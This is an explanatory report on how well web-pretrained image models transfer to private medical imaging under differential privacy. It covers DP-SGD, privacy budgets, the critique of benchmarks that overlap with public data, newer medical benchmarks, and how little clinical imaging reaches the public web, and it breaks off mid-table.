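# Distribution mismatch between web-scale public pretraining data and private domains such as medical imaging

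## What do pretraining, private training and distribution mismatch mean?

Developers of AI for medicine, law or finance seldom train a model from scratch. They take a model pretrained on a very large public dataset, usually gathered from the web, and adapt it with their own smaller set of records. This works best when the public data resembles those records, but people in sensitive fields keep such records off the web.

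Suppose a hospital has 12,000 chest X-rays, each labeled by a radiologist as showing pneumonia or not. Privacy rules forbid the hospital to share the images. Because 12,000 images is a small number for a modern image model, the hospital's engineers download a model that a company trained on millions of web photographs of dogs, cars and plates of food. They want to turn it into a pneumonia detector that they can give to other clinics without exposing their own patients. This is difficult because the photographs look nothing like X-rays, and because protecting the patients reduces the detector's accuracy, more so for a small hospital than a large one.

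### Ways of using a pretrained model

An image model is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) adapted a model with 72 million weights to chest X-rays. To train a model, a program repeatedly runs some examples through it, measures the error with a formula (the loss), works out which direction to move each weight to reduce the loss (the gradient), and moves all the weights a small step that way.

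Pretraining is training on a large general dataset before anyone adapts the model to a specific task. Sometimes people have sorted the pretraining images into categories. In self-supervised pretraining there are no human labels, and the model learns to predict parts or views of an image from other parts or views. In both cases, the useful result is the model's features, the list of numbers it computes for an image just before its final answer. *On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning* (Thaker, Wu et al., 2023) uses a network that turns each image into 512 such numbers. If those numbers capture edges, textures and shapes that also matter in an X-ray, the model has little left to learn from a hospital's private data.

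The engineers can adapt the pretrained model to the X-rays in several ways. In fine-tuning, they continue training on the X-rays with all or some of the 72 million weights free to change. In linear probing, they freeze the pretrained model and train only one linear layer on top of its features. For a yes-or-no question and 512 features, that layer has 513 weights, one for each feature plus a constant.

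Zero-shot use involves no training on the hospital's X-rays. It suits models that have learned from pairs of images and captions, such as OpenAI's CLIP. The engineers write two sentences, "a chest X-ray showing pneumonia" and "a normal chest X-ray", and the model picks the one whose features are closer to the image's. Patients lose no privacy this way, since the model isn't trained on their records. At the opposite extreme, training from scratch starts with random weights and uses only the hospital's images.

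Researchers usually report several of these side by side because the differences show how much the public and private data each contributed. If fine-tuning beats training from scratch, the public data helped, and if fine-tuning barely beats zero-shot use, the private data added almost nothing.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

The source distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of each combination of input X (here an image) and label Y in the pretraining data, and the target distribution Q(X,Y) does the same for the hospital's data. Distribution mismatch means that P and Q differ. P can be factored as P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X), where P(X) is the probability of each image and P(Y|X) is the probability of each label given the image. Q factors the same way, and P and Q can differ in either factor.

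Under covariate shift, the distribution of images changes, P(X) ≠ Q(X), but the relation between image and label does not, P(Y|X) = Q(Y|X). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs that then has to classify cartoons of them. The pixels are different, but a cartoon cat is still labeled a cat. In medicine, a common cause is a change of equipment, according to the survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024). For example, a model may be trained on images from one manufacturer's scanners and then used on images from another's.

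In looser usage, covariate shift covers differences in both patients and scanners. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) separates the two by treating the image as an imperfect measurement of the patient's anatomy, which nobody observes directly. It limits its counterpart of covariate shift to differences between patients, such as age or genetics, and calls scanner differences acquisition shift. If only the patients differ, a sufficiently flexible model carries over to the new population unchanged, provided its training data covered the same range of people. A new scanner produces a different image of the same lung, so engineers have to align or translate the images.

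Concept shift is a change in the relationship between image X and label Y, so that P(Y|X) ≠ Q(Y|X). Castro and colleagues give the example of an international project whose health centres follow slightly different annotation policies or employ annotators with different levels of experience. A senior radiologist at one centre might label a faint shadow "pneumonia" while a trainee at another labels the identical image "no finding". Collecting more images does not fix this. Unless someone knows how the policies differ, the centres may have to relabel part of the data by hand.

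Moving from web photographs to chest X-rays brings both shifts at once. The inputs change from colour photographs to grey-scale projections of the inside of a body, and the labels change from categories such as "dog" to diagnoses such as "pneumonia", which the source labels don't include. A standard statistical remedy for covariate shift weights source examples by Q(X)/P(X), so that those resembling the target count more. But if the web collection holds hardly any X-rays, P(X) is close to zero for those images and there is almost nothing to reweight. Pretraining can still help if the layers below the final one compute features that are useful for X-rays, because the hospital can then train a new final layer.

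### What differential privacy promises

Removing names from the X-rays does not make the trained model safe to share, because large networks memorise parts of their training data. Attackers have extracted training images from such networks or worked out whether a given record was in the training set. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (Chen, Afonja et al., 2026) calls differential privacy (DP) the de facto framework for dealing with this. DP is a property of the training procedure, which must be randomised.

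Let M be the procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record, say the hospital's archive with and without one patient's X-ray. Then M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

One person's record can make training at most e^ε times more likely to produce any given kind of model, apart from a tiny added probability δ. The smaller the privacy budget ε, the closer the probabilities with and without that record, and when ε and δ are both 0, the result cannot depend on the data. The guarantee holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power and any outside knowledge, and nothing the attacker computes from the released model can weaken it. The model can still learn general facts, such as what pneumonia looks like, because they do not depend on any one patient.

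Suppose an attacker gives even odds that a certain patient's X-ray was in the archive. Leaving δ aside, inspecting the model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 2,980 at ε = 8. The attacker's confidence can therefore rise from 50% to at most 73% at ε = 1 and at most 99.97% at ε = 8.

The second guarantee gives almost no protection against an attacker who has already narrowed the matter down to a yes-or-no question. Berrada and colleagues argue that few attackers know that much. They consider an attacker who knows every other record and must pick the missing one from a list of equally likely candidates. At ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, they calculate that the attacker could guess right more than half the time only after cutting the list to about 18. Whether that is enough protection depends on how much an insider, an insurer or a relative already knows.

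There is no agreed threshold for an acceptable ε. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a practical guide, rates ε ≤ 1 as strong protection, ε ≤ 10 as reasonable and anything higher as weak. Five of the privacy experts interviewed in *We Need a Standard* (2025) regarded ε ≤ 4 as common or ideal, and another described values above 10 as "basically no privacy". Deployed systems often use values near the lenient end. For example, Google released a Spanish next-word model for its Gboard keyboard at ε = 8.9.

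The privacy guarantee given by a quoted ε depends partly on δ, which should be far below one divided by the number of records. Ponomareva and colleagues justify this with a worst case in which each record has probability δ of being completely exposed. In that case, the expected number of exposed records among 12,000 X-rays would be 0.012 with δ = 10⁻⁶ and 12 with δ = 10⁻³.

The privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If it covers single images and a patient contributed five, that patient's ε is up to five times larger, so ε = 2 per image becomes up to ε = 10 per person, and δ gets worse too. A hospital that wants to protect people must define a record as everything one person contributed. Chen and colleagues describe this guarantee as strictly stronger but more demanding.

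The guarantee also covers only the data used in private training. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) stress in *Position* that when a hospital pretrains a model on public web data and fine-tunes it privately, the people in the web data get no protection. This is part of a wider dispute over public pretraining.

### One step of private training

The standard way to train with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the form used for deep networks. It changes ordinary training by limiting the size of each example's gradient and adding noise.

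1. Draw a random batch of about B images from the N in the dataset, so that each image has a chance of B/N of taking part. For each image i, compute its own gradient gᵢ. Ordinary training needs only the average over the batch.
2. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C, replacing gᵢ with gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C). Gradients shorter than C stay as they are, and longer ones shrink to length C without changing direction.
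3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by B.
4. Move the weights against the resulting noisy gradient, by a distance that the learning rate η sets.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, a batch has two images, and C = 1 and σ = 1. The first image is unusual and has the gradient (3, 4), of length 5, which clipping scales down to (0.6, 0.8). The second has the gradient (0.3, 0.4), of length 0.5, which clipping leaves unchanged. Their sum is (0.9, 1.2). If the noise is (−0.7, 1.1), the noisy sum is (0.2, 2.3), and dividing by the batch size gives an average gradient of (0.1, 1.15) for the update. Without clipping and noise, the average would be (1.65, 2.2).

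Private training clips each image's gradient before adding noise because there is otherwise no limit on how much one unusual X-ray can change the weights. After clipping, no image can shift the sum of the gradients by more than C, so noise proportional to C can hide whether that image was in the training set. The drawback is that clipping reduces the influence of unusual cases, from which the model might have learned most.

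### Why small datasets suffer most

Every step leaks a little, and software known as a privacy accountant adds up the leaks. Berrada and colleagues give a rule of thumb for the total:

ε ≈ B√T / (σN).

T is the number of steps. Leakage grows with the square root of T, because the leaks at each step are random and partly cancel, so four times as many steps double ε. Doubling the noise level σ halves ε. ε rises with the batch size B and falls with the dataset size N, because each image takes part more often when batches are larger or the dataset is smaller. The clipping length C does not appear because, as *Lap2* (2026) explains, DP-SGD scales the noise to C separately, after the accounting.

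The rule gives proportions, not exact values. In an example from Abadi and colleagues with B/N = 0.01, σ = 4 and T = 10,000, the rule yields 0.25, while their accountant yields about 1.26 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The rule leaves out a constant and a term that grows as δ shrinks. It also becomes inaccurate when σ is small, where leakage climbs much faster than the rule predicts. Partly for that reason, practitioners favour large batches, which let them use a larger σ.

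What the hospital feels is the noise left in the averaged gradient, which is σC/B for each weight. Solving the rule for σ and substituting gives

noise per weight ≈ C√T / (εN).

For a given privacy budget and length of training, the noise is inversely proportional to the number of patients and does not depend on the batch size. A hospital with a hundredth of the patients therefore has a hundred times the noise. It can reduce the noise somewhat by training for fewer steps, at the risk of stopping before the model has learned the task, or by accepting a larger ε.

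The number of trained weights matters as well. DP-SGD adds independent noise to every weight, and the length of a vector of independent random numbers grows with the square root of how many there are. With p trained weights, the total noise is therefore about √p times the noise per weight. The signal gets no such boost: the average of the clipped gradients is never longer than C, whether the model has 500 weights or 500 million. For ε = 1 and 2,500 steps, the formula gives these lengths for the noise in one step:

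| Private images | Linear probe (513 weights) | Full fine-tuning (72 million weights) |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 0.09 C | 35 C |
| 1.2 million | 0.0009 C | 0.35 C |

When the hospital fine-tunes everything, the noise is about 35 times as long as the longest possible signal, and exact accounting would make it several times worse. Training can still work because the noise points in a new random direction at each step and partly cancels, while a useful gradient keeps pointing roughly the same way. Still, Berrada and colleagues report a common belief in the field that DP-SGD performs worse as models grow. Theory partly supports this. For convex losses, which mathematicians can analyse fully, Ponomareva and colleagues give an excess training error of the order of √p/(εN), which depends on the same three quantities in the same way. Deep networks do not have convex losses, so the bound is only a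 guide for them.

Pretraining is attractive because it touches no private records and so uses none of the privacy budget. It may also shorten the private training, and if the features are good, the hospital needs to train only a 513-weight probe. If the features fit X-rays badly, the engineers may have to retrain more of the network for longer, which under privacy protection uses more of the budget or makes the model less accurate.

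### Scoring a classifier

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is a poor measure when disease is rare. If 5% of patients have pneumonia, a classifier that answers "healthy" every time is 95% accurate. Medical studies therefore often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

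Suppose a detector gives two patients with pneumonia the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three patients without it the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a sick patient with a healthy one. The 0.9 is higher than all three healthy scores, and the 0.4 is higher than two of them, so the sick patient scores higher in five of the six pairs and the AUROC is 83. A perfect ranking gives 100 and guessing gives 50. A program that always answers "healthy" also gets 50, because it gives everyone the same score and a tie counts as half.

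AUROC measures how often a detector scores a sick patient above a healthy one, so it does not change if a second hospital differs only in having a larger share of sick patients. It also does not determine the cut-off between "pneumonia" and "healthy", and a clinic that adopts the detector may have to set its own.

### The question

Hospitals, banks and law firms keep their records off the web for the same reason they want them protected in training, so Tramèr and colleagues expect such data to be "only poorly represented" in public pretraining collections. How much does web pretraining still help on such data, with and without formal privacy protection? What can developers do when no public data resembles their own?

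## Why did researchers doubt the early successes of public pretraining?

Private training from scratch does badly on large image tasks. The usual benchmark is ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million web photographs in 1,000 categories such as "car" and "dolphin". *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022) trained a network on ImageNet alone at ε = 8 that classified 32.4% of the test images correctly. *TAN Without a Burn* (Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles, 2022) raised this to 39.2% at the same ε, using small-batch runs, which take little compute, to find good training settings. The best models trained only on ImageNet without privacy protection reach at least 86.7%.

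Public pretraining nearly closed that gap. De and colleagues pretrained a network on JFT, Google's collection of 4 billion labeled web images, then fine-tuned it on ImageNet with DP-SGD and reached 86.7% accuracy at ε = 8. Berrada and colleagues later reached 86.8% at the much stricter ε = 1 with a larger network. The results were similar on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten categories such as cats and airplanes.

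| Private dataset | Public pretraining data | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 56.8% | 81.4% | De and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 94.7% | 96.7% | De and colleagues |
| ImageNet | none | not reported | 39.2% | Sander and colleagues |
| ImageNet | JFT | 84.4% | 86.7% | De and colleagues |
| ImageNet | JFT, larger network | 86.8% | 88.5% | Berrada and colleagues |

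Researchers had similar success with language models, and a general recipe emerged. The blog post *Differentially private deep learning can be effective with self-supervised models* describes it as pretraining on cheap public data "from the task domain", then fine-tuning privately on a moderate amount of labeled data. Its examples of domains are vision and language, but vision is broad enough to include both holiday photographs and chest X-rays.

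### When the private data looks like the public data

In 2022, Tramèr and colleagues questioned whether these experiments involved any private learning. Their paper won a best paper award at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in 2024.

In most of the experiments, the researchers called one set of web photographs public and another private. Tramèr and colleagues point out that every CIFAR-10 class has an identical label in ImageNet. A model pretrained on ImageNet therefore already recognizes cats and airplanes, and private fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 only has to adapt it to small, coarse pictures. This is a mild covariate shift with almost no concept shift, unlike the move from photographs to X-rays.

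Researchers deleted near-duplicates of ImageNet pictures from JFT before pretraining, but this does not answer the objection, because both datasets are still samples of the same kind of web photograph. Abadi and colleagues, who in 2016 were apparently the first to combine public pretraining with private training, did address this objection. They pretrained on CIFAR-100 before training privately on CIFAR-10, and argued that the two datasets have different classes. Later papers used much larger public datasets and did not discuss how they differed from the private ones.

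The JFT experiments also reversed the labels "public" and "private". They treated JFT as public and ImageNet as private, although any researcher can download ImageNet. *Differentially Private Image Classification from Features* (2022), which used JFT for pretraining, states that the JFT datasets "are not publicly available".

The clearest reason for doubt was that a model could do almost as well without private data. OpenAI's CLIP, pretrained on 400 million images from the web, classified 96.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly zero-shot, which counts as ε = 0. De and colleagues needed ε = 8 to reach 96.7%. The models differ, so the half-point gap is not an exact measure of what the private data contributed. But the best models score about 99% on CIFAR-10, so private training could add at most three points to CLIP's accuracy.

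A higher score on a test like this may come from better private training or from a better pretrained model. In the last two rows of the table, accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 8 rose from 86.7% with the smaller network to 88.5% with the larger one. The larger network was also more accurate without privacy protection, at 89.9% against 88.5%. Stronger pretraining thus accounts for 1.4 points of the 1.8-point gain, and the other 0.4 came from a smaller loss of accuracy to privacy.

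Comparing papers was even harder because each team chose its own public data. Tramèr and colleagues found private CIFAR-10 results that relied on CIFAR-100, ImageNet with or without labels, 2,000 random ImageNet pictures, or a single 600 × 225 pixel image designed for pretraining.

Overlap of this kind is harmless if the goal is only to classify photographs of everyday objects, but such photographs rarely need to be kept private. CIFAR-10 matters to privacy researchers only as a stand-in for sensitive data such as hospital scans or personal messages, so it has to resemble the real task in the ways that make that task difficult. Tramèr and colleagues accept that earlier teams used these datasets as illustrations, and they credit that work with showing that complex models can have formal privacy without a devastating loss of accuracy.

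Tramèr and colleagues raise two further concerns that better benchmarks would not settle. Web data can contain sensitive material that people never meant to share so widely. The strongest pretrained models are also too large to run on personal devices, so users have to send their data to a cloud service.

### Transfermania and Privacyland

How much the overlap matters depends on whether real sensitive data resembles the web. Tramèr and colleagues describe two possible worlds. In "Transfermania", public data represents all the sensitive tasks people care about. A hospital could then download a web-trained model, use it zero-shot or fine-tune it slightly, and lose little accuracy to privacy protections. Improvements in public models would automatically improve private ones, and the CIFAR-10 results would fairly indicate performance on sensitive data.

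In "Privacyland", sensitive tasks have little in common with any public data. The hospital's model would have to learn most of what it needs from patients' records under DP-SGD, and the 39.2% on ImageNet would be a better indication of what to expect than the 86.8%. Progress would require better private training methods.

The authors suspected that many applications are closer to Privacyland, but they did not measure this. They wrote of the overlap between public and private data, "We posit that this will not be the case in many applications". They supported this with a web-trained model, BASIC-L, that did barely better than guessing on medical tissue images, and with earlier reports that transfer learning brought only minor benefits on some medical tasks. Neither piece of evidence involved fine-tuning with DP. In a 2024 AIhub interview, *Considerations for differentially private learning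 with large-scale public pretraining*, Kamath still said that it "remains to be seen" whether models built this way are useful in real applications.

The two worlds are extremes, and different tasks may belong to different ones. Public data could turn out to serve chest X-rays well and bank records badly. To find out, Tramèr and colleagues asked researchers to test on data that people have reason to protect. They suggested sensitive datasets that institutions had already released for research, such as the hospital records in MIMIC, the chest X-rays in CheXpert, email collections, and the user reviews from the Netflix Prize, but deliberately did not prescribe a benchmark. They also urged researchers to keep improving private training without public data, whichever world turns out to be real.

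### Tests that answered the call

*Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023), an overview of the field, also cautions that results on benchmarks resembling web data may overstate the usefulness of public data where privacy matters. Several teams then ran new experiments. Berrada and colleagues pretrained a model on natural images, fine-tuned it privately on chest X-rays, and came close to the accuracy of the same model without privacy. Thaker and colleagues tested whether public features still help private training when the public and private datasets differ.

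Tramèr and colleagues took the X-ray result as evidence for Transfermania, but noted that Berrada and colleagues had not trained a private model from scratch for comparison. If such a model did equally well, pretraining would not have improved the result. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) includes this baseline for chest X-rays.

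Tobaben, Shysheya and colleagues (2023), in *On the Efficacy of Differentially Private Few-shot Image Classification*, set out to fix the overlap problem by choosing private datasets that range from easy to hard. They scored the difficulty of transfer by comparing two ways of using the pretrained model without privacy:

TD = 100 · (A_all − A_head) / A_all.

A_all is the accuracy after fine-tuning all the weights, and A_head is the accuracy after linear probing. If linear probing does as well as full fine-tuning, TD is 0. If full fine-tuning reaches 90% and linear probing reaches 45%, TD is 50, and the pretrained features need a lot of reworking.

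With 100 labeled images per class, their model scored above 90% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers with a high TD, it scored just over 20% at the looser ε = 2, while random guessing would score 10%. Both datasets have ten classes and the pretraining was the same, so success on CIFAR-10 does not reliably predict success even on other photographs. TD also depends on the number of classes and the size of the dataset, so it is not a pure measure of mismatch.

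The most direct response to these doubts came in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, by Mokhtari, Kodeiri, Tramèr, Kamath and colleagues (2026). The paper proposes two medical benchmarks: CheXpert, which has 224,316 chest X-rays from 64,540 patients, and EyePACS, which has 35,126 training photographs of retinas graded for diabetic eye disease. Under the proposal, researchers would report results at ε = 1, 3, 5 and 8, separately for four public data settings: no public data, ImageNet, LAION-2B (a web collection of 2 billion captioned images), and any public data.

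The team also tracks zero-shot results, so that nobody can claim a record at ε = 3 that a public model already beats at ε = 0. They use CIFAR-10 and ImageNet only for training from scratch, which cannot involve overlap with public data. A public leaderboard lists the privacy accountant used for each result, because a tighter accountant can make the same training run look better.

Mokhtari and colleagues then checked whether techniques that had worked on CIFAR-10 also worked on medical images. De and colleagues had combined several to raise accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.8% to 79.7%. One of these, a way of rescaling a network's internal values called normalization, generally helped on the medical images too. Others did not carry over reliably:

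- Larger batches helped in 80% of the CheXpert experiments but did not help on EyePACS.
- Averaging each image's gradient over several shifted or flipped copies generally helped on CheXpert but not on EyePACS.
- Averaging the weights over the course of training helped only occasionally, although De and colleagues had found that it always did.

Medical subject matter may not be the main reason. EyePACS has about a sixth as many training images as CheXpert, and Mokhtari and colleagues fixed the number of passes through the data, so larger batches left EyePACS with few training steps. With more passes, larger batches did help one model on EyePACS. The team says that two datasets and a handful of network designs are too few for conclusions about the whole field. Still, the results show that a technique tuned on CIFAR-10 needs testing again before a hospital relies on it.

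The same doubts apply to text. *SynBench* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that learn from private documents and generate synthetic ones that an institution could share. Earlier researchers had mostly tested such methods on product reviews, paper abstracts and similar text, which the underlying language models had probably seen in pretraining. *SynBench* uses nine datasets from medicine, finance and law, including MIMIC, which only credentialed researchers can obtain.

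Researchers found that overlap between private data and pretraining data can inflate scores. When they increased the share of "private" samples that had leaked into the pretraining data of OLMo-2, a language model, classifiers trained on its synthetic text improved by up to 3.4%. The gain is small, but it came from exposure that the stated privacy guarantee (ε) does not cover. Datasets with greater estimated overlap also tended to produce more realistic synthetic text, with a rank correlation of 0.76, but there were very few datasets and they also differed in length and subject.

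### What private-learning papers test on now

Many researchers still use the old pairings. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) lists 17 claims of record accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, eight of which relied on public photographs from ImageNet, JFT, CIFAR-100 or CIFAR-10 itself. Bao and Bindschaedler also re-ran 11 recent methods and reproduced all the reported results, but only seven methods fully delivered the claimed improvement when the dataset or network changed. Improvements shown in narrow tests thus did not always carry over fully, even between ordinary image benchmarks.

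Newer papers include similar tests. *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) includes private fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 after pretraining on ImageNet, the kind of pairing that Tramèr and colleagues criticized. *Differentially Private Model Merging* (2026) appears to go further by taking both its pretraining set and its private set from CIFAR-10, in a setup meant to "better reflect practical workflows". *Jacobian-Guided Anisotropic Noise Reshaping for Enhancing Representation Utility under Local Differential Privacy* (2026) treats the CIFAR-10 training images as public and the test images as private. It also uses corrupted versions of the test images, which adds some covariate shift but leaves the ten classes unchanged.

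These examples show that the habit survives, but not how common it is. Theorists have also begun to study the mismatch directly. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) repeats the objection about ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and analyzes a mismatch in which the fine-tuning data is a rotated copy of the pretraining data. A rotation is far simpler than the change from a photograph to an X-ray, but it lets theorists vary the size of the mismatch with a single number, the angle.

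## How much medical data does the public web hold?

Tramèr and colleagues suspected that public data represents sensitive fields poorly, and the figures for medical imaging support this. Hospitals make billions of scans a year, but web crawlers can collect only a small, unrepresentative selection of them.

### What hospitals produce and what researchers can get

*ImageNet, RadiologyNET, or RadImageNet?* (Kršul, Vičević and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors worldwide perform more than 4.2 billion radiological examinations a year. This is an average for 2009–18 and covers only examinations that use ionizing radiation, so it excludes MRI and ultrasound. Many of the examinations are dental. Health Imaging, a trade news site, reports that the United States had 320 million dental X-ray examinations in 2016, or 29% of the world's dental total. That implies about 1.1 billion worldwide, roughly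 a quarter of the 4.2 billion.

NHS England's *Diagnostic Imaging Dataset Annual Statistical Release 2024/25* (2025) lists 49.9 million imaging tests, including 23.5 million X-rays, 11.5 million ultrasounds, 8.3 million CT scans and 4.9 million MRI scans. The provisional monthly figures in NHS England's *Diagnostic Imaging Dataset Statistical Release* (2026) add up to 8.0 million chest X-rays in the year to March 2026, or about 22,000 a day.

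Open chest X-ray collections are small compared with the number of X-rays hospitals take. MIMIC-CXR, which is larger than CheXpert, has 377,110 images from 227,835 examinations (Rückert, Bloch and colleagues, 2024, *ROCOv2*). English hospitals perform that many chest X-ray examinations in about ten days.

Web crawlers cannot download even these collections, because users must accept an agreement to get access. Stanford gives CheXpert to people who register and accept a research agreement, which allows only non-commercial research and forbids them to share the images or try to identify patients. MIMIC-CXR is on PhysioNet, a repository of clinical data, which requires users to prove their identity, complete a course on research with human data and sign an agreement not to share the files.

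The shortage is worse for three-dimensional scans. According to *Project Imaging-X* (Tang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 1,000 open medical imaging datasets, CT-RATE is among the largest public collections, with 25,692 chest CT scans. In *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the archive of a single health system, Michigan Medicine. That archive holds 10 million three-dimensional volumes, from nearly 1 million brain and nerve imaging studies of 450,000 patients. This is almost 400 times the number of scans in CT-RATE.

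Researchers can build larger datasets by pooling public collections. *Vision Foundation Models in Radiology* (2026), a review, lists one project that used 160,000 public CT scans from several centres. The review also lists private sets of 105,184 lung CT scans and 75,861 brain MRI scans.

Headline totals for open data can mislead because they often count slices or small patches cut from one large image. The 1.5 million CT images in AbdomenAtlas, for example, are slices from only 5,195 volumes. A few datasets also account for most of the total. Tang and colleagues found 39 labeled collections of CT slices with about 1.4 million images in total, and 874,000 came from a single contest on detecting bleeding in the brain. Seven collections covering the abdomen and pelvis had about 1,500 images altogether.

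### Why the archives stay closed

Under the Privacy Rule of the US health law HIPAA, hospitals, insurers and their contractors may use or disclose identifiable health information only where the rule permits or requires it, as it does for treatment and billing (45 CFR 164.502(a)). A hospital would need each patient's written authorization to post identifiable scans for anyone to download (section 164.508). A review board can waive that requirement for a particular research project (section 164.512(i)), but the waiver does not make the scans public.

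The rule no longer applies once a hospital has de-identified the data, which it can do in two ways under section 164.514(b). A qualified expert can determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small, or the hospital can remove 18 listed kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers, device serial numbers, all dates more specific than a year, and full-face photographs "and any comparable images".

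In the European Union, Article 9(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "data concerning health" unless an exception in Article 9(2) applies. The exceptions include explicit consent (point a), medical care (point h), and scientific research that has a basis in EU or national law and proper safeguards (point j). The UK kept this article after leaving the EU. Anonymous data falls outside the regulation, but under Recital 26, data remains personal if anyone could identify the patient by means they are reasonably likely to use.

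Neither law bans publishing scans outright, but both make it laborious. Getting consent is hardly practical for an old archive such as Michigan Medicine's, which goes back to 1995. The hospital would have to trace 450,000 people, some of whom have died.

Removing identifiers is also difficult. Hospitals store scans in a format called DICOM, which keeps information about the patient and the examination in the same file as the image. *VISION* (2024), a paper on managing radiology images for the US veterans' health system, calls these files extremely sensitive for that reason. Deleting the name from the patient information is not enough, because some machines print it into the image and a radiologist may mention it in the report. Software can also reconstruct a patient's face from the slices of a head scan.

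Labeling medical images also takes radiologists' time. VinDr-CXR is an open set of 18,000 chest X-rays from two Vietnamese hospitals. Three radiologists labeled each of its 15,000 training images and five read each of its 3,000 test images, for a total of 60,000 readings. English hospitals could take as many chest X-rays as the whole dataset contains in less than a day.

A hospital that pays to prepare medical data gains little from giving it away. It bears the blame if someone identifies a patient, and it loses exclusive control of an archive that it could use for its own research or license to a company. The review *Foundation Models Meet Medical Image Interpretation* (Jiao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) also points to differences between institutions, which make pooled data harder to use.

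When a subject is underrepresented in public pretraining data, developers can usually add more examples. Thaker and colleagues point out that developers cannot do this with privacy-sensitive data, and that institutions often cannot even pool their private datasets.

### What does reach the web

Medical journals are the main source of public scans. Rückert and colleagues downloaded the October 2022 version of the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, and extracted 16.3 million images from about 4.8 million article packages. They used two classifiers to discard multi-panel figures and non-radiology images, which left 188,537 images, or 1.2%. They then removed duplicates and images with restrictive licences or useless captions, and made some further selections. The final dataset had 79,789 images, which is about the number of imaging tests the NHS performs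 in 14 hours.

Other teams report far more images from the same archive. Nie, He and colleagues (2025) built MedConcept-23M from 6.2 million articles and described it in *An Explainable Biomedical Foundation Model via Large-Scale Concept-Enhanced Vision-Language Pre-training*. It has 23 million images with captions and medical terms, or 3.7 per article. Rückert and colleagues had 3.4 per article before any filtering, so MedConcept-23M probably includes most of the figures in its source articles, and only a small part of it can be radiology.

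Teaching material is the other large source, especially in pathology, where doctors examine stained tissue under a microscope. *Quilt-1M* (2023) contains about a million pairs of tissue images and text. According to *Effortless Vision-Language Model Specialization in Histopathology without Annotation* (2025), 802,144 pairs came from 1,087 hours of educational YouTube videos, 133,511 from Twitter posts, 59,371 from journal articles and 22,682 from the web collection LAION-5B. Another team removed poor-quality images and those showing the narrator or overlaid text, which left 232,039 pairs, less than a quarter of the total. Radiologists also post teaching cases on sites such as Radiopaedia.

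Patients publish medical images too, such as photographs of rashes and wounds or phone pictures of their own X-rays. HIPAA does not apply to a patient who does this, and Article 9(2)(e) of the GDPR makes an exception for data that a person has manifestly made public. These images seldom come with a reliable diagnosis.

### How a published picture differs from a clinical scan

A journal figure usually shows one slice that an author chose because the disease is visible in it. Zhao and colleagues note that a single brain study can contain hundreds of slices across several scans, taken from different angles and with settings that bring out different tissues. Their archive averages about ten volumes per study. A radiologist has to find the abnormal slice or establish that there is none. Training on figures does not teach a model to do this search, because the author has already chosen the slice.

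Saving a CT image as an ordinary JPEG also discards most of its brightness levels. A CT scanner measures how strongly each point in the body absorbs X-rays, in Hounsfield units, a scale on which air is −1,000 and water is 0. Scanners typically record about 4,096 values (12 bits), and hospital files can use up to 16 bits. An ordinary JPEG has 8 bits per colour channel, enough for 256 shades of grey.

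Whoever makes the JPEG has to compress the range of values or cut it. Compressing all 4,096 values into 256 shades puts 16 neighbouring values into each shade, so the brain's grey and white matter, which differ by only about ten units, may look the same. Cutting the range to a common soft-tissue window of −160 to 240 gives steps of about 1.6 units, but it turns everything below −160 black, including nearly all of the lungs. A radiologist at a workstation can switch between windows, but a model trained on the JPEG has only the one the author picked.

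Published figures are also often smaller than the original images, and they lose the record of how many millimetres each pixel covers. That record matters for lung nodules, because doctors decide how to manage them partly by their size.

Authors add arrows, letters and circles to figures to show readers where to look. A model could learn to associate an arrow with disease, which would be useless on a hospital scan without arrows. Captions are also a weak substitute for a radiologist's report, which covers the whole examination and records normal findings as well as abnormal ones. Rückert and colleagues had to classify the type of scan by hand because many captions did not state it. Some captions contained only "Figure 1".

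The choice of cases may be the hardest difference to correct. Doctors write case reports about patients who are unusual, while much routine imaging is done to rule disease out. *A dataset of clinically similar image pairs from citation-linked case reports* (2026) contains 86,825 JPEG images, and 31.4% of them carry the label "mass/lesion". Its mix of scan types is also far from that of a health service:

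| Type of scan | Share of NHS England tests, 2024/25 | Share of case-report images |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 47% | 15.5% |
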